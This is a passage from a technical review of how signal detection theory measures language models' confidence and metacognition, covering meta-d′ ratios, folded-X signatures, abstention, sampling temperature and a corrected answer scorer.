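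In Rahnev's test, dividing by d′ removed most of the effect of difficulty, and the ratio was only 0.18 standard deviations lower in the easiest condition. The ratio still depended somewhat on how high the ratings were overall, rising by about 0.27 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded them to be higher. This matters for language models because many of them give high ratings to almost everything.

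A ratio can also exceed 1 if the confidence rating uses evidence that the answer did not. In simulations in *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023), an independent second clue raised the ratio to 1.7, and a more reliable one raised it to 4.5. Language models could produce such ratios when their answers are sampled. Sampling from two options at a temperature above zero has the same effect as adding random noise to the logit difference before comparing it with zero. The noise lowers d′ but does not alter the logits, so a confidence rating based on the logits could use less noisy evidence than the sampled answer did.

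### Stated confidence in three large models

The clearest use of this method on language models is in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a passage from a sentiment dataset was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each item was given in a new conversation, with 20,000 items for the sentiment task and 10,000 for each of the others.

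| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
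| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio was reliably below 1, so the ratings always lost some of the evidence behind the answers. GPT-5's ratio hardly changed between tasks, while its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 and mostly followed the difficulty of the task. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

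A fairly high ratio doesn't guarantee useful ratings. On the missing-word task, Mistral had a ratio of 0.69 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Low sensitivity is part of the reason, but an ideal observer with a meta-d′ of 0.86 and a continuous scale would still reach about 0.64. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from coarse ratings. Outside the sentiment task the models used less of the scale, and Mistral used essentially two of its five points. Fitting meta-d′ allows for coarse ratings, but they still leave many ties for a person deciding which answers to check. The design of the scale therefore matters, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-d′ to compare different confidence scales on language models.

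GPT-5's lead is also hard to interpret. It ran with its default medium reasoning effort, while DeepSeek ran without its thinking mode, so the difference between them may come from the extra reasoning rather than a more general ability to judge answers.

These ratios are indirect evidence about how stated confidence relates to the evidence margin. One would expect a ratio of 0.8 if the model stated a slightly noisy version of its margin, but equally if the rating came from another cue of similar quality, such as the length or clarity of the sentence. Distinguishing these explanations requires the margins themselves, which outsiders cannot obtain from GPT-5.

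### Moving the criterion with a warning

In a separate experiment, Servajean and Servajean changed the prompt to warn that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A model that takes risk into account should require more evidence before giving that answer, and *c* should move accordingly.

GPT-5 did this on all three tasks. On the speech-or-writing task, *c* was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. Assuming a d′ of 2.3, the move from −0.13 to −1.21 means that GPT-5 gave the answer it was warned about on 48% of the sentences where that answer was right, down from 85%, and on 1% of those where it was wrong, down from 10%.

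The other models' criteria shifted less. On sentiment, GPT-5's criteria under the two warnings differed by 1.56, compared with 0.55 for Mistral and 0.18 for DeepSeek. Most shifts went in the expected direction, but in two comparisons (DeepSeek on the missing word and Mistral on speech or writing) one of the warnings made no significant difference. Servajean and Servajean tested the direction of the shifts, not whether their size suited the risk. According to Landy, people in perception experiments typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

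A shift in *c* alone doesn't prove that a model used its uncertainty about each sentence, because the model could have switched to the safe answer at random. The stability of d′ helps rule this out. To reach 48% by random switching, GPT-5 would have had to abandon the risky answer 43% of the time regardless of the evidence. Its wrong uses would then have fallen only to about 6%, and d′ would have dropped from 2.3 to about 1.5. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ between these two conditions, which suggests that GPT-5 mostly gave up the risky answer where its evidence was weak. In the missing-word task, however, one warning changed GPT-5's d′ by 41%, so that warning did more than move a threshold.

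### Questions without two options

The ratio can be computed only for questions with two possible answers. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has thousands, and the model always writes one of them, so d′ can't be computed because there are no signal-absent trials and no choice between two responses.

An analyst can still apply the formula to such data by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two states and the confidence level as the response. But d′ then measures how confidence differs between right and wrong answers, which is also what meta-d′ measures. Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness by confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 for any model. The remaining variation mostly reflects unequal spreads. In Cacioli's data, the ratios ranked the models in almost the same order as the z-ROC slopes did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. An earlier version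 of Cacioli's work used the ratio, and replacing it reversed the direction of the main comparison between models. Servajean and Servajean accept that researchers can relabel open-ended answers this way, but warn that the method's assumptions may then fail.

Cacioli's replacement is one of Dayan's measures, which applies to any number of possible answers. It uses entropy, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome measured in bits. An outcome with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that disappears once the confidence is known:

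$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}=\frac{H(\text{correct})-H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The numerator, called metacognitive information, is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. Cacioli's flat model scores 0 because its confidence never changes, and the graded model scores 1 because its confidence reveals every error.

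Dayan works through data from a person who judged the tilt of a faint striped pattern 998 times and was right 855 times. At that accuracy, the uncertainty about whether a given answer was right is 0.593 bits of entropy. The person was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence trials, which give entropies of 0.093 and 0.793 bits respectively. Subtracting their weighted average from 0.593 leaves 0.094 bits, so the confidence ratings removed about 16% of the uncertainty. High-confidence answers were almost always right, but most trials had low confidence, which left the outcome quite uncertain.

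This percentage does not measure efficiency in the same sense as meta-d′/d′. Dayan calculates that an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 gains 0.052 of a possible 0.89 bits from confidence, or about 6%. The same calculation gives about 32% for a d′ of 3, even though both observers use all their evidence and have a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1. The entropy version therefore indicates how much an observer's confidence would help someone who relies on it, but a low value may only mean that the questions are hard. Dayan's other version divides by the information available to an ideal observer with the same d′, which corrects for difficulty but again requires a two-option task.

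Mutual information also ignores whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* describes the lack of any requirement that confidence levels be in order as an advantage. But a model that reported 95% whenever it was wrong and 60% whenever it was right would score a perfect 1, with an AUROC of 0. Analysts therefore need to check separately that accuracy rises with confidence, as Cacioli did.

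The estimate also depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Finer confidence levels can add information, but small samples can make confidence look informative when it isn't. Cacioli divided the scores into eight bins, then shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times to estimate how much information would appear by chance, and subtracted that amount from the original estimate.

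### When the model creates the trials

In a perception experiment, the experimenter decides whether a signal is present before the observer responds. In an open-ended test, the signal is the correctness of the model's answer, which is not determined until the model has written it. The same model then produces the score that is supposed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Each model therefore faces a different Type 2 test. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a stronger one gets only the 10 hardest wrong. The stronger model's errors may be near misses that are harder to recognise, so it could have a lower Type 2 AUROC without being any worse at judging its answers. The same problem arises within a single model when a new prompt or a higher temperature changes its answers. The scores change too, so a difference in AUROC could come from either.

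The spread of the distributions also has a different source in language models than in perception, where repeated presentations of the same stimulus produce different evidence. A language model that always takes the top-scoring token gives essentially the same logits each time it receives the same prompt, so the spread comes mainly from differences between questions. This is also true of two-option tests. As a result, d′ depends on both the model and the question set, and adding a hundred easy questions would raise it.

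The same cause can also produce both an error and a high score, as a common misconception does. In the standard signal detection model, high-confidence errors are the tail of a normal distribution, so they become rarer as the threshold rises. Errors from misconceptions may not follow that pattern, and a stricter threshold might leave most of them in place. Cacioli found nearly straight z-ROC lines for all four models, which shows that normal distributions describe the scores reasonably well over the tested range but doesn't explain why particular wrong answers score highly.

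A model that must always answer and cannot say how sure it is has no Type 2 criterion of its own. Whoever later decides which scores to trust sets that cut-off.

An experimenter can regain control by supplying equal numbers of right and wrong answers and asking the model whether each is correct. Whether an answer is right then no longer depends on the model, every model judges the same answers, and "True" and "False" provide a proper two-way choice with its own d′. However, this measures how well a model judges answers it is given, which may differ from how well it judges its own. The difference could be large, given how much the prompt changed the token probabilities of fixed answers in Kim and Kang's experiment.

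## Experiments with controlled evidence

Experimenters can also control the trials by deciding in advance how strongly each question favours one answer. For example, they can ask which of two circles is larger, make the sizes nearly equal or very different, and measure how the margin changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this with three kinds of image. For the city question, they used the ratio of the two populations in the same way.

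The aim was to find out what the margin represents. It might track a single internal quantity, the model's noisy estimate of the evidence, from which an ideal observer could work out the chance of being right. Or it might be a preference score that mixes in irrelevant features or weights the evidence badly, and is higher for right answers only on average. Good calibration can't distinguish these possibilities, because a fitted temperature can make either kind of score match accuracy.

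### Statistical decision confidence

The test comes from research on perception in people and animals. Statistical decision confidence is the probability that a choice is correct, given the observer's internal evidence. The true strength of the evidence, Δ, is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. The observer has only a noisy version of it,

$$d=\Delta+\varepsilon$$

and chooses A when *d* is positive. As in the standard signal detection model, the chance of being right rises with the size of *d*. Kumaran and colleagues call *d* the latent decision variable. Nobody can observe it directly, so they tested whether the logit difference behaves like a quantity that always rises with *d*. If it does, four patterns (the "signatures") should appear:

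1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A grows.
2. The logit difference, with its sign, rises with the signed evidence.
3. Among questions with equally strong evidence, answers with wider margins are right more often.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, margins widen on right answers and narrow on wrong ones. On a graph the two lines start together and spread apart, like an X folded in half, so researchers call this the folded X.

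Almost any score that responds to the evidence would pass the first two tests. The third is harder. With normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and a true strength of 0.5, a choice is right 62% of the time when *d* has a size of 0.5 and 82% of the time when it has a size of 1.5. The fourth is the least intuitive, since one might expect strong evidence to widen every margin. The same noise gives these averages:

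| True strength | Share right | Average size of *d*, right answers | Average size of *d*, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

At a strength of 2, an error requires noise below −2. Noise that low is rare, and noise far lower is much rarer, so most of these errors fall just below zero.

This result depends on how quickly the tails of the noise thin out. If the noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, wrong answers would have the same average margin at every strength, and the error line would be flat. With even fatter tails, the line would rise. Misconceptions could have this effect, since they produce errors with wide margins.

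People's confidence can show the folded X. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, asked five trained listeners which ear was receiving faster clicks, and asked 27 untrained people which of two countries had more inhabitants. In both tasks, stated confidence rose with the evidence on right answers and fell with it on wrong ones. They also listed as a signature an average confidence of 0.75 when the evidence is zero. This is higher than the 0.5 chance of being right because the observer can't tell that the evidence is zero, and a *d* of 0.80 usually comes from real evidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, found that the average is 0.75 only if evidence strengths are spread evenly over a range from guessing to near certainty. Kumaran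 and colleagues did not test this signature.

### Contrast, size and shape

The third and fourth signatures require *d* to vary while the strength stays fixed. In people, *d* varies on its own, but a language model computes the same logits every time it is given the same image. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images at each strength that differed only in features that should not matter.

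In the contrast task, the model picked which of two patches of random visual noise had higher contrast, and every image used new noise. The size task showed two circles, one above the other, each shifted at random by up to six pixels. In the shape task, the model judged whether a rounded square was more angular or more round, while the square's size and position varied slightly. These variations between images alter the logits slightly and so take the place of ε.

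But this makes it harder to say what the signatures rule out, because one fault of a mere preference score is that it also mixes in irrelevant information. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of a model that must judge which of two items appeared more often in an experiment, but can't separate that from how familiar each item is in general. They say the signatures need not hold in such a case. However, if general familiarity is roughly normally distributed and unrelated to the evidence in the experiment, it only makes ε larger, and all four signatures still hold. They fail only for other kinds of irrelevant influence, such as one with fat tails. A model that shows all four signatures may therefore still have irrelevant information in its margins.

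Three open models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B) answered directly with one word or letter. Gemini Flash 3 did only the contrast task of these three tasks. It reasons before answering, and its margin was read before the reasoning finished.

The models' choices and signed margins followed the evidence, but some models had strong biases. When the circles were equal, Qwen called the lower one larger only about 12.5% of the time, and it chose the lower circle half the time only when that circle's radius was about 6% larger. Gemma 4 was right on only 50.9% of the size questions, so Kumaran and colleagues excluded the size task for that model. For the shape task, they set the boundary between angular and round where each model's own answers switched, so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with the model's usual boundary.

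The third signature held throughout. For Qwen on contrast, the margin predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the true contrast difference and 0.926 for both together. The improvement from adding the true difference is consistent with the theory, since the experimenter has the exact strength and the model doesn't. For Gemma 4 on shape, the margin predicted correctness less well than true strength did (0.815 against 0.908), but using both raised the AUROC to 0.922.

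Kumaran and colleagues sorted the images into four bins to hold strength fixed, though difficulty still varies somewhat within each bin. On the contrast task, one extra unit of margin within a bin multiplied the odds of being right by about 62 in Qwen, 2.0 in Gemma 4, 1.7 in Gemma 3 and 1.4 in Gemini. The same margin therefore means very different things in different models, so an observer has to fit the conversion from margin to probability separately for each one.

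The fourth signature appeared in every case but one. Some of the slopes, which show how fast the margin changed as the evidence grew, were:

| Task | Model | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Qwen2.5-VL | +8.1 | −1.1 |
| Contrast | Gemma 3 | +48.7 | flat |
| Contrast | Gemma 4 | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Contrast | Gemini Flash 3 (standardised) | +13.8 | −19.1 |
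| Size | Qwen2.5-VL | +7.2 | −3.7 |
| Shape | Gemma 3 | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Shape | Gemma 4 | +150.9 | −34.6 |

The tasks and models use different scales, so only the signs are comparable between rows. Kumaran and colleagues treat the flat line for Gemma 3 as neutral because it neither falls, as the theory predicts, nor rises. The Laplace example shows that a flat line is compatible with a latent decision variable whose noise has fatter tails, but accepting flat lines also makes the test easier to pass.

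### City populations

The city question was the only one of these tests without an image. Kumaran and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs from 5,000 large cities and measured the evidence as the base-2 logarithm of the population ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds 1. This is a poor measure of the evidence a model has, because a model may know a small capital better than a large industrial city, and the ratio doesn't reflect that.

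Qwen was right on 61.8% of the pairs. It chose city A 65% of the time, and it chose city B half the time only once B was about 1.7 times as large as A. The population ratio therefore predicted individual choices only weakly, but the average logit difference rose roughly linearly with the ratio.

All four signatures were present. Each doubling of the ratio widened Qwen's margins by 0.30 on right answers and narrowed them by 0.15 on wrong ones. Gemma 3, tested on every pair in both orders, had an accuracy of 60.5% and a clearer folded X, with changes of +0.68 on right answers and −0.59 on wrong ones. Errors caused by misconceptions should have wide margins, so the narrowing on wrong answers suggests that misconceptions did not cause most of the errors on lopsided pairs. These margins are averages, though, and could hide a minority of confident mistakes.

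These margins would still be of little use for choosing which answers to check, since their AUROC was only 0.59 in both models. The signatures concern the direction of a relationship, and with 50,000 comparisons even a weak relationship is easy to detect. Among pairs with similar ratios, an extra unit of margin multiplied Qwen's odds of being right by only 1.36, whereas the factor would be roughly 2.7 if the raw margin were already the log odds of being right. A margin can thus track a model's internal evidence accurately even when that evidence is poor.

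A folded X in margins also doesn't guarantee one in stated confidence. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, now an old model, answered 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan 87 times. Its average stated confidence stayed between 93 and 97% across three question formats, while its accuracy ranged from 78 to 88%. GPT-4's stated confidence showed only a weak folded X that depended on the format, whereas people's confidence separated right from wrong answers more clearly.

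### Withholding doubtful answers

A signal that predicts a model's errors might still be unrelated to what the model does next. To check, Kumaran and colleagues gave Qwen its contrast answers along with the images and asked it whether to output each answer or abstain. They told Qwen to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, and added that abstaining would disappoint the user.

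Qwen abstained on 87.7% of the trials. Its original answers were 92.2% accurate over all trials and 99.95% accurate over those where it did not abstain. The margin predicted abstention better than the true contrast difference did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796), and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.843. Among images of similar difficulty, Qwen was still more likely to abstain when the margin was narrower.

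Kumaran and colleagues describe the policy as near-optimal. That description is reasonable for which answers Qwen withheld, but not for how many. Qwen withheld 88 of every 100 answers, and 91.2% of those were correct. At that accuracy, at most 22% of the withheld answers could have had less than a 60% chance of being right, so a model that applied the instruction literally would have released most of them.

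Kumaran and colleagues arrived at the 60% figure by trial and error. More permissive prompts made the model answer nearly everything, and stricter ones made it abstain on nearly everything, so they chose a wording that produced both responses. In signal detection terms, the model separated safer answers from riskier ones well, but its criterion was far from the one in the prompt. An operator who wrote "60%" and expected a 60% threshold would lose most of the correct answers.

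Qwen's decisions also matched a simple threshold on the margin less closely than the raw agreement rate suggests. On 91.6% of the trials, Qwen made the same decision as a rule that withheld the answers with the narrowest margins. If Qwen and the rule abstained equally often, chance alone would give 78% agreement, and the rule would have withheld about a third of the answers that Qwen released. These results are correlational, and showing that confidence causes abstention requires changing the model's activations.

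### Blurred scenes

Kumaran and colleagues also tested a harder visual task using CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. They asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 whether two groups had the same number of objects, or whether a certain kind of object was present, and blurred the images to make the questions harder.

Accuracy fell to between 72 and 76%. The margin still predicted correctness at a given level of blur, and adding it to blur raised the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. It also added information beyond measurable features of the scene, such as crowding and the number of different objects. But there was no folded X:

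| Question | Model | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Qwen2.5-VL | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Equal numbers | Gemini Flash 3 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Object present | Qwen2.5-VL | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Object present | Gemini Flash 3 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

These slopes measure how the margin changes as the image becomes clearer. Margins widened for right answers but stayed roughly flat for wrong ones, except in Qwen's counting, where they widened slightly.

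A sharper picture does not favour "yes" or "no", whereas a larger lower circle is evidence for "below". The theory's prediction requires a known evidence scale and a known relationship between that scale and *d*, and CLEVR provides neither. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude only that the margin carries information about correctness beyond blur and scene difficulty, and leave open whether it fits or violates statistical decision confidence. A violation could mean that the model uses irrelevant information, ignores relevant information or combines the evidence badly. This caution is justified, but it means that a folded X supports the theory while its absence does not count against it.

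Rausch and Zehetleitner offer a more specific explanation, which Kumaran and colleagues do not discuss for this result. The folded X depends on the assumption that the observer can't tell how hard each trial is. If the observer knows the strength, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the log odds of being right are 2 × strength × the size of *d*. As the strength rises from 1 to 2, the average size of *d* on errors falls from 0.53 to 0.37, but the average log odds rise from about 1.1 to 1.5. An ideal observer who can see the difficulty therefore becomes *more* confident in errors as trials get easier. Similarly, a driver looking at a traffic light through heavy rain can see the rain, and so should doubt every judgement, right or wrong.

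Blur is also visible, and if a model lowers all its margins when a picture is blurred, that would push the error line up and could cancel its usual fall. Studies of people fit this explanation fairly well. Rausch and Zehetleitner found that confidence in errors fell in tasks that varied the evidence itself, such as the rates of clicks or the ratio of two populations. Studies in which it rose controlled difficulty with a separate feature, such as how soon another image covered the first. The language models' results divide in the same way, with the folded X appearing for contrast, size, shape and population but not for blur. If this explanation is right, the absence of the folded X would be a sign of better-informed margins, but nobody has yet tested this for CLEVR.

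### Probability or strength of evidence

A margin that passed all four tests could still reflect either a computed probability of being right, which accounts for how reliable the evidence is, or the strength of the raw evidence, with no adjustment for reliability. Psychologists call the first the Bayesian confidence hypothesis and the second confidence in raw evidence space. Both rank answers in the same order at any given level of reliability, so, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge, the signatures can't distinguish between them.

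In *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) varied the difficulty of a task to separate how far the evidence is from the midpoint from the odds of being right. If someone reports high confidence whenever the evidence is at least one standard deviation past the midpoint, the signal detection formula for log odds (d′ times that distance) gives odds of being right at that threshold of 1.6 to 1 when d′ is 0.5, 2.7 to 1 when it is 1, and 7.4 to 1 when it is 2. To keep the odds at 2.7 to 1, they would have to move the threshold to 2, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations respectively.

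Participants judged the tilt of a striped patch at three levels of contrast, in three experiments with 20 people each. The second experiment announced the difficulty before every trial, and the third kept it constant for 120 trials at a time and gave feedback. Xue and colleagues measured each threshold's shift by dividing the difference between its hard and easy values by their sum. The average shift was between 0.09 and 0.19 in units of evidence and between 0.44 and 0.51 in log odds. People mostly kept their thresholds at the same level of evidence, as the raw-evidence account predicts. During the third experiment the thresholds moved partly towards the probability pattern, so practice may change how people judge their confidence.

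Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) used an artificial image network as a stand-in for human vision in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*. They computed the network's confidence by seven rules and compared the results with the ratings of 60 people who had identified noisy handwritten digits. The network's evidence margin, the difference in raw evidence between its top two options, matched the ratings best overall. In the averages they report, however, all seven rules produced a folded X, including those based on probabilities. Simulations in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* produced the same pattern both when confidence came from the same evidence as the choice and when it came from a separate evaluation.

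None of this determines which account fits a language model. Xue and colleagues would count the output of a network's last layer as raw evidence, so logits would be raw evidence by definition. But the difference between two logits is also a log odds, which pretraining fits to the text that follows. The two accounts predict different results when reliability changes, and an experiment can measure that difference.

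Kumaran and colleagues varied only the difference between the two options, so their data aren't enough to answer the question. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* similarly argues that a proper test in people has to vary a feature's reliability as well as its value. For the contrast task, an experimenter could show each contrast difference with and without extra interference, then compare accuracy at the same margin.

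Suppose the interference lowers d′ from 2 to 1, and a given margin corresponds to 88% accuracy on clear images. Answers with that margin on degraded images should also be right 88% of the time if margins reflect the probability of being right, but only about 73% of the time if margins reflect raw evidence. In the second case, a temperature fitted on clear images would make the model overconfident on degraded ones, and the overconfidence would not be detectable from the margin alone.

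## Experiments that vary the sampling temperature

The experiments above changed the evidence and kept the sampling the same. Other researchers ask the same questions at several sampling temperatures, which changes how the model draws its tokens but not what it has learned.

Signal detection theory predicts that if an experimenter pays listeners more for each tone they detect, they will say "yes" more readily but won't hear any better, because only their criterion for saying "yes" changes. Changing the temperature looks similar, since the network itself stays the same. On this analogy, a new temperature should raise or lower a model's confidence scores overall without changing how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

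### Temperature as a criterion

Before collecting data for *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) registered the prediction that the AUROC would vary by at most 0.016 between *T* = 0.1 and *T* = 1.0. The confidence score was the length-averaged log-probability. Three open models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which has had no training to follow instructions) answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 answers.

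It did not. These are the results for TriviaQA:

| Model | AUROC, *T* = 0.1 | AUROC, *T* = 1.0 | AUROC, *T* = 2.0 | Criterion, *T* = 0.1 | Criterion, *T* = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.836 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 over the full range of temperatures on both question sets. Accuracy fell in every case. On TriviaQA, the base model's accuracy dropped from 59.2% at *T* = 0.1 to 33.6% at *T* = 2.0.

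The criterion did move, but in the opposite direction to the one Cacioli's account of the analogy implies, in which low temperatures correspond to cautious responding. By the usual formula, a criterion of −2.88 means that about 99.8% of answers clear the cut-off, whether they are right or wrong. Cacioli set the cut-offs from the scores at *T* = 1.0 and kept them there. Answers written at a low temperature have high log-probabilities, so nearly all of them pass, and fewer pass as the temperature rises. The model itself has no threshold that changes. (A cautious system prompt didn't produce a clean shift either. It led to some refusals and slightly lower sensitivity.)

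The analogy with a hearing test fails because changing a language model's temperature can change its answer, whereas changing what the experimenter pays doesn't change the tone. The score and the correctness label then both belong to the new answer. Cacioli pointed out this weakness in advance.

A higher temperature can raise the AUROC while lowering accuracy. Suppose every question has two options and a margin of 2, and the top option is right 80% of the time. Near *T* = 0 the model always prints the top option, so its accuracy is 80%. All its answers have the same log-probability, so the AUROC is 0.5. At *T* = 2 it prints the other option in 27% of runs, and accuracy drops to 64%. Most of those answers are wrong and all of them have low log-probabilities, so the AUROC rises to 0.76.

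The margins have not changed. The AUROC is higher because sampling introduced extra errors, which the score is good at detecting. This does not help a user, because keeping only the high-scoring answers restores accuracy to 80%, its level near *T* = 0, but leaves 27% of the questions unanswered.

Cacioli argues that higher temperatures separate right answers from wrong ones better because they spread the scores out. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which spreading them out doesn't by itself change. Something else has to reorder the answers, and the slips would do that.

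### Before or after tempering

Cacioli doesn't say whether the software recorded log-probabilities before or after it applied the temperature, and part of the interpretation depends on this. If it recorded them afterwards, then at *T* = 0.1 nearly every token would have a probability close to 1, and the scores would cluster near zero regardless of the model's underlying uncertainty. If it recorded them beforehand, temperature could affect the scores only by changing which tokens the model sampled.

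A fall in average log-probability as temperature rises doesn't show whether the software records log-probabilities before or after tempering, because the average falls in both cases. For a two-option question with a margin of 2, the average log-probability of the printed answer goes from −0.13 at *T* = 0.1 to −0.66 at *T* = 2 if recorded before tempering, and from 0.00 to −0.58 if recorded after. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found that mean log-probability falls as temperature rises and attributes this to the flatter distribution, but drawing less likely tokens would have much the same effect.

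Programs differ in whether they return log-probabilities from before or after the temperature is applied. Version 1 of vLLM, a program for running open models, returns them from before, according to a thread on its forum, *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*. Cacioli used a different program, llama-cpp-python. Anyone who compares log-probabilities across temperatures or uses a fixed cut-off needs to check first which kind the program returns. *Reliability Under Randomness* reports that answers from instruction-tuned models were more likely to be correct when their mean log-probability was above −0.5, but the share of answers above such a cut-off shrinks as the temperature rises.

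The size of the AUROC increase is also in some doubt. Cacioli sorted the scores into 20 bins of equal width and counted answers in the same bin as ties. If most scores at low temperatures fall in the top bins, the ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Cacioli reported that the AUROC held up when each bin contained an equal number of answers. But when Cacioli reanalysed the same models' answers for the follow-up study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, using eight equal-count bins and apparently the same correctness labels, Mistral's AUROC at *T* = 1.0 was 0.855 instead of 0.713. The base model's AUROC hardly differed (0.839 against 0.836).

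The other measure of sensitivity, d_a, rose clearly only in the base model, from 1.03 to 1.57 on TriviaQA. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it went from 1.43 to 1.50, with overlapping confidence intervals, and Mistral's values depended heavily on the binning. The evidence that temperature changes discrimination is therefore fairly good for the base model and weak for the other two.

### Fluency and truth

Cacioli used forced decoding to measure sensitivity without sampling. The experimenter feeds the model a chosen answer token by token and records the probability the model gives each token, so temperature doesn't affect which answer the model scores.

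Cacioli compared the scores of correct answers with the scores of wrong answers that the model wrote at *T* = 1.0, using the highest-scoring accepted wording for each correct answer. In most conditions d_a was close to 0, so the score did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. When random wrong answers replaced the model's own errors, d_a rose to between 1.7 and 3.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed.

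Cacioli concludes that the models have a real signal of truth, but that the fluency of their errors hides it. The first half of the comparison is partly true by construction, however. A model writes a particular wrong answer because that answer has a high probability, so the correct answer to the same question usually has a lower one. The correct answer may also be at a disadvantage because it comes from a reference list and may not be worded as the model would word it.

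The comparison with random wrong answers is too easy, because a model only has to recognise what kind of answer the question asks for, such as a painter rather than a river. A third test in the same study is better evidence of knowledge. For 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the models chose between the right answer and three wrong ones that Cacioli had matched to it by subject and length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 97.5% of the time, Mistral 94.5% and the base model 80.4%. This test is still limited, because the wrong options were not the ones each model was most likely to generate.

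A high length-averaged log-probability shows that an answer is typical of what the model would write in that context. This is some evidence that the answer is true, since the score separates right answers from wrong ones across questions. It is much weaker evidence when the alternative is an error that is just as typical of what the model would write.

These experiments don't test the evidence margin directly. Cacioli planned to repeat the analysis with the logit of the answer's first token, which would be closer to the margin, but postponed that work. When a model answers directly, its logits for the first token are the same at every temperature, so the margin between the two leading first tokens can't change. A temperature sweep then shows only what happens when the model samples an answer other than the one the margin favours.

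### A faulty scorer

The follow-up study used the same answers plus those of a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, for a total of 224,000. In July 2026, Cacioli published a corrected version because the program that marked the answers was biased against some models.

The program compared each answer with a list of accepted answers, allowing for small differences in spelling, but often rejected a correct name inside a longer sentence. In the March study, a human check of 1,200 judgements had already shown that it missed 30.1% of correct answers. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models are much wordier than others, although Cacioli had argued at the time that the error lowered every result about equally.

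The corrected scorer also accepts any answer that contains an accepted name as a run of whole words. This raised agreement with the human markers from 0.76 to 0.86. The next table shows how the correction changed the results on TriviaQA at *T* = 1.0. "Information" is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes.

| Model | Accuracy, old scorer | Accuracy, corrected | Information, old scorer | Information, corrected |
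|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 27.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 14.3% | 15.1% |

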